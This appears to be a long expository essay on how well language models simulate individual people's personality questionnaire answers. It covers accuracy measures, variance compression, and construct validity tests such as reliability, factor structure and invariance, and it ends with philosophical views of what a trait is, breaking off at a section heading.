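Park and colleagues ran this test on 1,052 US adults. In the November 2026 version of their study, Claude Opus 5.5 filled in the 44-statement Big Five Inventory for every participant five times, working from a different description each time. The shortest description gave only the participant's age, sex, race, political party and ideology. The other four were a paragraph the participant had written about themselves, their survey answers, the transcript of their two-hour interview, and the survey answers and transcript together.

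The profile was sparse, like the accountant's, but its five facts did not include occupation. The prompt also mixed acting with guessing, since Claude's instructions were to answer as the person would and then to predict how the person had answered.

| Description | Within-person correlation | Mean absolute error | Agreement beyond chance | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
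| Self-written paragraph | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Surveys and interview | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Same people, two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The first two measures compare scores on the five traits, and the last two compare answers to single statements. The spread is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real answers.

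The measures in the top row seem to conflict. The correlation of 0.73 suggests a decent likeness, but the error of 0.65 points is the same as the researchers got by giving everyone the sample average, and the agreement of 0.03 is close to zero.

### How one profile can fit almost everybody

A single profile correlated well with all three people in the earlier example, the nurse, the accountant and the teacher. This can also happen with people who are far less alike, such as the two invented people below.

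| | Open. | Consc. | Extrav. | Agree. | Neurot. | Correlation with the average profile | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | | |
| Dina | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Emil | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Dina is outgoing and a bit disorganised, while Emil is shy and very orderly. They are 2.2 points apart on extraversion, yet the same predicted profile correlates well with both of them. The errors in this example are about as large as the real errors in the demographic simulation.

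In Dina's case, 86% of the covariance between her profile and the average one comes from neuroticism alone, on which most people score low.

The economic games in the same study show this in real data. Participants played five games for money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give another participant. The demographic simulation had a within-person correlation of 0.56 with people's choices across the games. But in predicting who gave or cooperated more within each game, its average correlation was 0.04, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own retest. The 0.56 arises mostly because some games draw larger amounts than others from everyone.

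For the Big Five, they report an across-person correlation for the interview simulation but none for the demographic one. The best substitute is the agreement beyond chance, or Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often simulated and real answers would match if we shuffled the simulated answers among the participants. If a simulation gives everyone the same answer, shuffling changes nothing and κ is 0, however popular that answer is. So a simulation can't raise κ just by matching what people are usually like.

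The demographic simulation matched 35% of the participants' answers. Its kappa implies that about 33% would have matched if the answers had been shuffled. The participants repeated only 57% of their own answers two weeks later. On a five-point scale, kappa treats answering 4 instead of 5 as a complete miss, but the same rule applies to the retest, and the simulation's kappa was still only about a fourteenth of the retest's.

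Two parts of each person's error were twice as large in the demographic simulation as in the retest. On average, the simulation was off by 0.30 points on the overall level of a person's five scores and by 0.28 points on how far apart their high and low traits were. The within-person correlation reflects neither error.

The sample average is a demanding benchmark because calculating it requires the participants' scores, and Claude got the same error without seeing any of them. Claude therefore did well at describing Americans in general, but this isn't evidence that it can describe a particular American.

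### Compared with no information at all

If the five facts give the model little information, its answers should resemble those it gives with no facts. Park and colleagues tested this with their empty persona. Their supplement shows the Big Five result only as a point on a graph, so the usable figures come from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances that the participants also took.

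The demographic simulation gave the same answer as the empty persona (the default character) 75% of the time, and the same answer as the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations built from both surveys and an interview were closer to the person, matching the person 73% of the time and the default 64%.

The five facts were of some use, though. When the demographic simulation departed from the default answer, it matched the participant 49% of the time, compared with 62–67% for the simulations with surveys, interviews or both. The GSS is also a favourable test for these facts, because many of its questions are about politics and the prompt states the person's party and ideology. Even so, the demographic simulation was right 60.4% of the time, against 59.3% for giving everyone the sample's most common answer.

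### Is the problem the facts or the model?

A judge who knew exactly how demographics relate to personality would also do badly here. As calculated earlier, such a judge would lower the error only to about 0.63 if demographics explained 5% of the variance in a trait, and to about 0.60 if they explained 15%. The demographic simulation's error is 0.35 points above the retest error, and the judge would remove only 0.02 to 0.05 points of that gap. Roughly 85–95% of the gap therefore comes from information that the prompt did not contain.

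Those percentages are for age, gender and occupation, and race and politics may explain somewhat more or less. But to match the error of 0.47 that Claude reached with surveys and an interview, demographics would have to explain nearly half of the variance in personality, far more than any research on group differences has found.

The GSS allows a more direct check, because Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on it. The model learned from some participants how the five facts relate to each answer, then predicted the answers of others. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude, which had no such training. Participants who were asked the same questions again gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so learning the true relationships closed less than a tenth of the gap between Claude's accuracy and the participants' own consistency.

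They tried the same thing with a language model, fine-tuning the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' demographics and answers. Its within-person correlation on the Big Five was 0.68, lower than the 0.73 of Claude without fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on surveys and interviews instead, it reached 0.84. They suggest that a model with no information about the individual learns to reproduce the sample's typical answer. If so, typical answers would score roughly 0.68 on this measure, and Claude could reach most of its 0.73 without knowing anything about the person. This estimate is rough because Qwen is a different model, and because training it on exact answers rewards the most common answer, which can differ from the average.

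The choice of model matters. GPT-4o, the older model used in the first version of the study, did much worse with the same facts.

| Demographic simulation | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-person correlation | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 (retest) |
| Error, all five traits | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.65 (sample average) |
| Error, extraversion | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.83 (random answers) |

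On extraversion, GPT-4o was less accurate than random answers. This can happen if a model places nearly everyone at the wrong level, and GPT-4o's simulated Spanish students were also far too introverted. The GPT-4o simulations also used a longer prompt, with step-by-step reasoning and notes the model had written in the role of social scientists, so the model was not the only difference between these simulations and the others.

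Claude's error was about 0.11 points lower than GPT-4o's, and by the estimates above, a future model could lower it by at most about another 0.05. Part of GPT-4o's error came from the model itself, but most of Claude's would remain even if Claude used its five facts perfectly.

For 200 participants, the researchers had Claude state a probability for every possible answer to the GSS questions instead of choosing one. The demographic simulation's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were correct about 70% of the time. But they contained almost no information about the individual. On a scale where 0 means no better than the sample's own percentages and 1 means perfect prediction, they scored 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the interview simulation and 0.28 for surveys and interview together.

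These questions were about attitudes and circumstances rather than personality. But the results suggest that Claude can represent how little can be known about a person from five facts, and that this uncertainty disappears when it has to pick a single answer.

### Simulated people who are too alike

The last column of the first table shows variance compression, or how much less simulated people differ from one another than real people do. For the Big Five statements, the standard deviation of the demographic simulation's answers was 0.42 times that of the real answers, so their variance was about 18% of the real variance.

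A standard deviation 0.42 times the real one is far too low for a simulated population, but it may be too high for a set of best guesses about individuals. If demographics explain 5% of the variance, those guesses should have a standard deviation only 0.22 times the real one. By that standard, Claude exaggerated the differences between demographic groups while making individuals too similar. Suchecki and Florès found the same over-determination for attitudes.

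Exaggeration of this kind could explain why the demographic simulation did no better than the sample average. Suppose the simulated scores have the right average, a standard deviation *s* times the real one, and a correlation ρ with the real scores. The squared error, relative to that of giving everyone the average, is then:

1 + *s*² − 2*s*ρ

Predictions are most accurate when *s* equals ρ, and once *s* reaches 2ρ they are no better than predicting the average for everyone. If demographics explain 5% of the variance, ρ can be at most 0.22. With ρ at 0.22 and *s* at 0.42, the squared error is 0.99 times that of predicting the average, and the mean absolute error would be about 0.65. The simulation could therefore rank people as well as their demographics allow and still barely improve on predicting the average.

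This calculation assumes that the trait scores are about as compressed as the single answers, and that the facts explain 5%. If they explained 15%, a spread of 0.42 would be about right and the error should have been 0.60. In that case Claude must have ranked people poorly or scored them at the wrong level, but the published figures don't show which.

More variety doesn't necessarily make a simulation more accurate. On the GSS, GPT-4o's demographic simulation had 0.94 times the real spread and Claude's had 0.70 times, but GPT-4o's was less accurate, at 56.2% compared with 60.4%. A simulated population can look realistic because each answer appears in the right proportion, even when the answers are assigned to the wrong people, as with the shuffled accountants.

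When researchers try out experiments on simulated people, compression makes the effects look too large. Researchers usually express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, and compression shrinks that spread. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, and the demographic simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. For the four experiments with a clear effect in real people, the missing spread accounted for about half of the excess.

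Someone who used these simulations to plan the four experiments would recruit two to four people per condition (or in total, for one experiment), but would need 21 to 145 to detect the real effects.

### What richer descriptions add

Adding surveys and an interview to the prompt closed about half of the gap in error between the demographic simulation and the retest. It also raised the spread of the simulated answers from 0.42 to 0.82 times the spread of real people's answers. Accuracy and variety should rise together when a prompt contains facts that distinguish people.

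The self-written paragraph helped surprisingly little, reducing the error from 0.65 to 0.63. The researchers had asked participants to describe themselves, including their personality, as they might to a stranger. One wrote about being close to family, having kind friends and loving the outdoors. These paragraphs helped most with openness and made no difference to neuroticism, perhaps because few people tell a stranger how much they worry.

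The interview covered worry, with questions on stress, depression, anxiety and rough patches in the past year. The interview reduced the error on neuroticism from 0.76 to 0.62, about twice the improvement on any other trait. A language model rated the transcripts of 200 participants as stating or implying the answer to 84% of the neuroticism statements, but only 29% of the openness statements. Across all 44 items, the transcripts contained a direct self-rating for fewer than 3%.

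In two further experiments, the researchers gave the model less of each interview. The within-person correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 when they deleted a random 80% of the transcript, and it was 0.82 when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary. So the benefit came mainly from what people said rather than how they said it, and about 24 minutes of interview would have provided most of the gain.

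Claude predicted the Big Five with a smaller error from the surveys than from the interview. This may be because the survey condition included a person's answers on the other traits. To predict someone's extraversion, for example, Claude saw their GSS answers and their answers on the other four traits, which show how they use the rating scale, such as whether they tend to choose the extremes.

All these figures come from people who returned for the retest. Another 415 completed the interview but did not return, and they were harder to predict. Their within-person correlation was 0.68 for predictions from demographics and 0.81 for predictions from surveys and the interview, so richer data helped as much as it did for those who returned.

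### When five hundred answers barely help

A second large study found much less benefit from richer data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulations of particular people, called digital twins. Each twin was given its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 from personality tests. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job.

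They also built twins from 14 demographic variables, including age, sex, education, income, religion, politics and employment status, but not occupation. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a share of the scale.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
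| 14 demographic variables | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than the demographic ones, and both were barely more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the person. When answers range from 1 to 5, an accuracy of 0.746 means being wrong by about one point on average. Even random answers score 0.629.

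The methods differ more clearly in their correlations, although all the correlations are low. Twins with no information still reached 0.080, probably because some of the studies showed different versions of a task to different participants, and each twin saw the same version as its human. Nothing else in the prompts distinguished one person from another. Adding the 14 demographic facts raised the correlation by 0.065 over this baseline, and adding the hundreds of other answers raised it by another 0.052.

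Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the Park study reported much higher correlations, but these were within-person. Their own correlations are across-person, which they argue social scientists need more often.

But the choice of measure can't explain everything, because richer data clearly improved accuracy on the GSS and reduced the error on the Big Five. The relevance of the data probably matters too. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from other attitudes and from long conversations about people's lives, while Peng and colleagues deliberately used new studies on subjects that the original questions might not cover. The economic games fit this explanation, because the richer simulations were no more accurate than the demographic one in those games, and the interviews gave some basis for inferring people's choices in only 5.5% of cases.

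Giving a model a hundred more facts about an accountant won't help it much in simulating how outgoing he is if none of those facts is related to that trait.

### Savers who know too much

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of simulation on attitudes to retirement. Two of the researchers also worked on the Park study. The participants were from France, Germany and Spain and had taken part in a European survey of people over 50. One simulation of each person used seven facts: country, age, gender, employment status, income, education and marital status. The other used about 175 of the person's survey answers, including those seven facts.

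The questions measured how far ahead people think, how much financial risk they accept, and how much they know about money. None of these is a Big Five trait, but the first two are similar lasting tendencies.

On opinion questions, the demographic simulations drifted towards the population average and produced too few people with strong views. They were also right too often on questions with a correct answer, making far fewer mistakes in financial arithmetic than real people and saying "don't know" far less often. The simulations given more survey answers had the same faults to a lesser degree.

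Even a careful judge who always picked the most likely answer would make too few mistakes, just as one who always guessed the most likely race would leave out most minorities. So a model may give too many correct answers even if its own knowledge of finance isn't leaking into the character.

The researchers also used simulations built from the GSS to try to reproduce an earlier American finding about who saves for retirement. The demographic simulations correctly showed that foresight, risk tolerance and financial knowledge each predict saving. In the original study, the effect of each also depended on the others. Only the simulations with more survey answers showed significant interactions of this kind, and some of those differed from the original in size or direction. Garzón and colleagues describe the demographic simulations as internally consistent but undifferentiated. Such simulations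 can reproduce a general rule about savers, but they contain too few unusual people, such as well-informed people who never plan ahead, to reveal an interaction.

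## What do questionnaire scores from a simulated person measure?

When a real man scores 2 on extraversion, psychologists expect him to talk less at parties than most people and to score low on a different extraversion questionnaire. They expect this because researchers have spent decades testing how well such questionnaires measure the traits they are named after, which is called construct validity. Researchers check whether each person's answers are consistent with one another, whether the statements fall into the expected groups, whether the statements mean the same thing to different kinds of people, and whether the scores predict behaviour. A questionnaire that passes these checks with real people may still fail them with simulated people.

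### Do the answers agree with one another?

A test is reliable if its measurements are consistent. Retest consistency is one form of reliability. Another is internal consistency, which is high when people who agree with one extraversion statement tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements whose answers correlate at *r* on average, after reversing the reverse-keyed ones, it is roughly:

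α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten statements with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*) tested 18 models. Each model rated every statement 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 short self-descriptions, five introductions and five answer formats. One self-description included the line "My favorite holiday is Halloween." Alpha, which measures how consistently the statements on a scale are rated, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM without instruction tuning. For the instruction-tuned version, it averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

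A negative alpha means that the answers contradict one another on average. One possible cause is agreement bias (agreeing with everything), which raises scores on some items and lowers them on reverse-keyed ones.

Serapio-García and colleagues put each statement in a separate prompt. According to St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, earlier studies gave models whole questionnaires at once, which skewed the results because each answer built on the previous ones. This can raise alpha artificially, because a model may match its later extraversion ratings to its first one. The ratings will then look reliable even if the first was arbitrary.

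Separate prompts remove this problem, but the persona can also make the answers too consistent. *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated 438 people who had taken two Big Five tests. Some prompts contained a person's answers to all 60 statements in the first test, while others contained only a label of high or low for each trait. The simulated people then rated the 40 adjectives in the second test.

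With the high-or-low prompts, GPT-4o's ratings on the eight neuroticism adjectives had a reliability of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the real people. The average correlation between two of these adjectives was 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for people, so GPT-4o's eight ratings gave little more information than one rating would have.

### Too little order and too much

Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together across people. The Big Five are five such groups. Researchers can derive the groups from the data, or they can use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify the groups in advance and measure how well the data fit.

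In the invented example below, half of each population agrees with "I am talkative" and half agrees with "I enjoy parties".

| Population | Agree with both | Agree with one | Agree with neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Simulation that guesses each answer separately | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Simulation that plays either an extravert or an introvert | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

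The averages are identical. But the first simulation contains no general extraversion to measure, and in the second, extraversion accounts for everything.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, gave GPT-4 the Big Five profiles of real people and had it answer a questionnaire as those people. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used 400 people and that GPT-4's scores correlated with their own at 0.90 to 0.94. However, GPT-4's answers were more consistent than the people's and fell into more clearly separated factors. The role-playing also became less robust as the roles grew more complex. Adding demographic facts changed the agreement for some traits and made the simulated scores better at predicting outcomes outside the questionnaire.

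The prompts already contained the personalities, so the high agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In the study by Huang and colleagues, people's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.80 on average. GPT-4o's scores on the second test followed the first-test answers in its prompts more closely than that, with a correlation of 0.91.

Answers that follow one trait too closely are a warning sign because a real person's answer never reflects only one trait. An extravert may love talking and hate crowds, and an anxious man may never be jealous. An item's factor loading is its correlation with the underlying factor, and the square of the loading is the share of variance in the answers that the factor explains. In people, the adjective "relaxed" had a loading of 0.36 on neuroticism, so the trait explained 13% of the variance. With GPT-4o and the high-or-low prompts, the loading was 0.98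 and the trait explained 96%. A psychologist who tested this adjective on simulated people would mistake a weak measure of neuroticism for an excellent one.

Giving GPT-4o all 60 answers reduced the loading to 0.61. The average correlation between neuroticism adjectives fell to 0.60, still well above the human figure.

A sparse profile doesn't include answers or trait levels, and may instead produce answers with too little order. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo answer ten Big Five statements as 150 Italian students, using only age, gender, field of study, housing and working status. In another 150 runs, the prompt said only that the respondent was an Italian university student. The simulated students varied more when the prompt included the demographic facts, but still less than 111 real students.

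The correlations between the simulated traits were wrong, and some had the opposite sign from the human ones. Five traits form ten pairs, and the match between the ten simulated correlations and the ten human ones was only 0.08 when the prompt included the demographic facts, compared with 0.37 when it didn't. Carpi and De Vincenzo suggest that the facts may evoke a separate stereotype for each trait, with nothing linking the traits within one person.

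Ten correlations are too few to show that the facts made things worse. If we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.08 runs from about −0.58 to 0.68, which includes 0.37.

### Ten factors instead of six

The English-language basis for HEXACO's six traits is a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. In *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026) repeated the study with simulated people. GPT-4 wrote 310 biographies, each with a name, age, occupation, hobbies and some facts about personality, and then rated the adjectives as each character. The mix of occupations followed the census for England and Wales.

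When Mercer and colleagues looked for six factors, they found recognisable versions of honesty–humility, extraversion and agreeableness, but not of conscientiousness or emotionality. They preferred a ten-factor solution, in which emotionality split into three factors, one of them mostly about being "womanly" or "gentlemanlike". Openness also split, and a new factor contrasted heroic characters with sedate ones.

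The number of factors is uncertain. Mercer and colleagues chose ten because that solution had the highest average alpha, 0.73, and some factors in the solutions with fewer factors had negative alphas. Negative alphas are strange for adjectives that load strongly on the same factor, and may mean that the calculation did not reverse-score opposites such as "messy" and "overneat".

Most members of a second simulated population had professional jobs, and GPT-4 had given them mild flaws such as "bad time management". The best solution for this population had eight factors, and honesty–humility no longer appeared. The six factors found in people have reappeared in several languages, but the simulated factors changed with the instructions for writing biographies. The simulated factors therefore seem to reflect what GPT-4 puts into biographies as much as how personality is organised.

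Mercer and colleagues also had several models answer a standard HEXACO questionnaire as the original 310 characters. Scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 had average correlations of 0.75 and 0.71 with GPT-4's adjective ratings, close to the 0.77 for GPT-4's own questionnaire scores. A small Llama model managed only 0.22. We would expect this if capable models pick up the same personality information from the same biographies.

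### Answers that sound good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Models show it strongly when they have no assigned persona. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, while a human sample averaged 3.55 and 3.04. These gaps are 1.6 and 1.1 human standard deviations. On extraversion, which is less obviously a virtue, GPT-5 was close to the human average.

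This bias can make separate traits look like one. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found correlations of at least 0.92 among four of the five traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning suggested that tuning moved scores in the desirable direction. These results describe the models' own answers, but a simulated person with a sparse profile may inherit much of the model's default character.

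Psychologists use reverse-keyed statements to catch people who agree with everything. This check doesn't work when a respondent can find a virtue in either answer. Mercer and colleagues checked 342 pairs of opposites and found simulated people who called themselves both "impressionable", which they explained as being open to new ideas, and "unimpressionable", which they explained as being steadfast. The same habit could help explain why the simulated students in Ferreira and colleagues' study claimed nearly every virtue on the lie scale.

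### The same statement with a different meaning

Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a trait give the same answer to a statement on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers first check that the statements form the same factors in each group, then that the loadings (how strongly each statement is related to its factor) are equal, and finally that people with equal trait levels agree with each statement equally on average. If men are less willing than equally anxious women to admit that they worry, the gap between men's and women's average scores will exaggerate the real difference in neuroticism.

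Simulated and real people can be two such groups. When Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with people's 60 answers written as full sentences, "imaginative" had a loading of only 0.34 on openness in the model's answers, compared with 0.82 in people's. For "intellectual", the loading was 0.99 in the model's answers and 0.51 in people's. A high openness score therefore suggests mainly imagination in a real person and mainly intellect in a simulated one. Huang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so this isn't a formal test of invariance, but loadings this far apart would probably fail one.

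Questionnaire items can also measure different things for simulated men and women. Of the 200 characters who answered "ladylike" and "unladylike" inconsistently in the HEXACO experiment, 199 were men who rejected both, so for them the adjectives measured gender rather than personality.

Data from real populations often fail these checks too. Bai and colleagues cite a study that compared East Asian and Northern European countries using the same 120 statements they gave to DeepSeek. Full invariance was hard to achieve, but adjustments made useful comparisons possible.

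### Other questionnaires and actual behaviour

Scores from two extraversion questionnaires should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores for other traits (discriminant validity). Serapio-García and colleagues tested this with a 300-statement questionnaire and the 44-statement Big Five Inventory.

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Average lead over different traits |
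|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, not instruction-tuned | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's lead was 0.48, above the required minimum of 0.40. But its scores for different traits still correlated at about 0.42 in absolute value, whereas the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. Some of the agreement between questionnaires may also come from the prompts. Both questionnaires used the same self-descriptions and prompt wordings, so a wording that encouraged flattering answers would have raised scores on both.

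The larger tuned models also reproduced many of the links found in people between Big Five scores and scores on 11 other tests of things such as mood, aggression, values and creativity. Those tests were also questionnaires, and a model can link low agreeableness with anger because the questionnaires' statements have related meanings. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that general language understanding explains the result.

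*Not Birds of a Feather* also compares questionnaire scores with the personality expressed in social media posts that the models wrote, and reports an average correlation of 0.67. This is better evidence, because writing a post is different from rating a statement. However, the prompts described the characters with adjectives such as "talkative" and "silent", which would affect both the ratings and the posts.

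*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the traits that 12 instruction-tuned models reported about themselves matched their behaviour in tasks. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that some would lose it points. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and was then told that the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between reported traits and task behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

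That result is weaker evidence against stable traits than it seems. Han and colleagues looked for links between trait scores and behaviour across 27 runs of the same model, which differed only in the system prompt, the temperature and chance. If the model had a stable trait, its scores would be nearly the same in every run, with almost no variation that could predict differences in behaviour.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait. A prompt describing an agreeable character greatly increased models' self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. A prompt describing strong self-control had no clear effect on risk-taking. Serapio-García similarly warns in the St John's College article that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and then behave aggressively under the same prompts.

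Prompted personalities do change some choices. *Not Birds of a Feather* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a partner for various tasks from six candidates with different personalities. Giving the chooser a personality changed its choice, but these agents chose their own type less often than chance, whereas people tend to associate with others like themselves. Across all 375 trials, including those in which the chooser had no personality, no agent picked the agreeable candidate.

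Huang and colleagues had more success with written scenarios about risks and everyday moral dilemmas. The models came closest to reproducing the links between traits and decisions seen in people when the prompt described someone's traits in full sentences, though safety-trained models generally gave inflated "moral" ratings. However, saying what one would do in a scenario is still a form of self-report.

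When a model was given a personality in these behavioural tests, the prompt stated its traits. With a sparse profile, the model must first infer the accountant's extraversion from his age, gender and job. Inferred traits might not reliably change the model's behaviour, even if stated traits did.

### Are these the wrong tests?

Bai and colleagues avoid factor analysis and construct validity. They compare these methods to a microscope, which can only check whether a simulation is already extremely close to real people, and argue that the field needs a telescope to see whether simulations are moving in the right direction. Human populations often fail tests of fit and invariance when compared with one another, so a simulation can hardly be expected to pass them, and a test that every simulation fails can't show which ones are improving. Bai and colleagues therefore measure how far simulations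 are from real averages, as in their age curves.

Pass marks for fit can mislead, because they can favour less realistic respondents over real people. In the study by Huang and colleagues, real people scored between 0.71 and 0.87 for the five traits on one common index of fit, below the usual minimum of 0.90. GPT-4o reached that minimum for three traits when its prompts said only "high" or "low".

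But researchers can use the same methods without a pass mark, by measuring how far simulated loadings and correlations are from human ones. Measures of construct validity can also show progress. In the table above, the correlation for the same trait rises from 0.59 in the small version of Llama 2-Chat to 0.82 in the large one.

Average scores don't show whether answers to different statements are correlated too weakly or too strongly. The three invented populations who answered the statements about talking and parties would look identical on an age curve. A model could learn how 45-year-olds typically respond to each statement and reproduce their average extraversion without connecting the answers. Its success would then reflect learned responses to particular wording rather than a simulated trait.

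Factor analysis also can't rule out that the scores reflect learned wording. Huang and colleagues converted the statements from several Big Five tests into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Statements about the same trait tended to cluster together, even though the analysis used no one's answers. A model could therefore produce the expected factors just by giving similar answers to statements with similar meanings.

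Reproducing correlations that the wording doesn't predict would be better evidence. "Envious" and "unenvious" are exact opposites, but people's ratings of them correlated at only 0.60 after one was reverse-scored. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.98 when it was given the high-or-low prompts and at 0.83 when it was given the 60 original ratings. Part of the human inconsistency is probably carelessness, but a simulation of how people answer questionnaires should reproduce that too.

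How much of this matters depends on what the scores are used for. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* points out that researchers can use these tests to describe and compare models' behaviour without assuming that models have human traits. Carpi and De Vincenzo accept using simulated respondents to draft statements and run exploratory tests, but not to replace people when validating a questionnaire.

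| Use | What the simulation needs |
|---|---|
| Finding confusing statements in a draft | Useful suggestions that people can check |
| Playing a character in a story | Stable traits that show in what the character says and does |
| Estimating a group's average score | Averages that match real people in that group |
| Comparing simulated groups | Matching averages, and statements that work the same way in each group |
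| Choosing statements for a new test | Human-like loadings and correlations |
| Predicting how people will act | Human-like links between the profile and behaviour |

A company that wants to know how 45-year-old accountants will react to a price rise may not need their personality scores. It could simulate the reaction directly and compare it with how real customers reacted. Adding a simulated extraversion score would be worthwhile only if it made the prediction more accurate.

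## What would make a simulated trait a real one?

A simulated accountant's answers could indicate introversion and pass every test of a good questionnaire, but it would still be unclear whether anything is introverted. The trait might belong to a real person, to the character the model plays, or to the model itself. Evidence about one of these is often of little use for judging the others.

### Whose trait is it?

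Suppose the simulated accountant scores 2 out of 5 on extraversion. If the score is meant to describe a real accountant, it is a prediction that can be checked against his own answers. The model doesn't need any traits of its own to get it right, just as a formula might accurately predict extraversion from age and job without having a personality.

If the score is a claim about the character, it is more like a statement about somebody in a novel. The evidence for it is his description and how he talks and acts when the model plays him. Age, gender and occupation don't determine how extraverted he is, so he has no level of extraversion until the model supplies one.

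A claim that the model itself has a trait needs evidence that the trait persists whichever character the model plays. If a model answers as a shy accountant and then as a loud actor, that shows only that it can play both. Its default character, which appears when the prompt doesn't describe anyone, is a better place to look for traits of its own.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, makes a similar distinction for AI copies of particular people. A copy can behave like its original, pass for human, or be an individual in its own right, with something to lose and consequences it can't undo. Brunet argues that the existing evidence comes from short conversations in which a system passes for human and questionnaires on which it matches a particular person, and that it hardly addresses individuality. A questionnaire persona has nothing at stake, because the researcher can restart it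 after every run and it can't lose a friend over an answer.

### What counts as a trait

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated traits as dispositions. Calling a glass brittle means that it would shatter if struck, not that anything is going on inside it now. Calling a man vain similarly describes how he would act if praised or ignored. On this view, the simulated accountant is introverted if he would hold back in a wide range of situations, of which filling out a questionnaire is only one.

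Gordon Allport, who founded much of trait psychology in the 1930s, thought traits were real structures in a person's nervous system. In his view, a trait makes a person treat different situations as equivalent, so a shy man sees a party, a phone call and a staff meeting as the same kind of threat. A trait in this sense both causes and explains behaviour.

Factor analysis treats extraversion as an unobserved common cause of people's answers, but it infers that cause from differences between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that this doesn't show each person contains an inner extraversion that drives their behaviour. Similarly, if a thousand simulated people produced a perfect Big Five structure, we still wouldn't know what caused any one of them to answer as they did.

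In a 2001 study, William Fleeson had people report several times a day how talkative, organised or anxious they had just been. A typical person's behaviour varied widely within a week, and introverts were often outgoing, but each person's average was stable. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. By that definition, the accountant could make a bold remark without being an extravert, and a single questionnaire can't show how his behaviour varies.

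Some researchers doubt that people have broad traits. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reported that measures of a trait seldom correlated above about 0.30 with behaviour in a particular situation. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris drew on experiments in which trivial circumstances, such as finding a coin in a phone booth, seemed to change whether people helped a stranger. He concluded that people mostly have narrow traits, such as courage in storms at sea but not on cliffs. The usual reply is that behaviour becomes much more predictable when researchers average it over many situations, as Fleeson's results suggest.

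Real accountants may not behave consistently across situations, so it is unfair to demand more consistency from a simulated one. But if narrow traits count, a simulation can easily have one. It may well have the trait of giving low ratings to statements about parties when its prompt mentions accounting, but that tells us little about what else it would do.

### Role play all the way down

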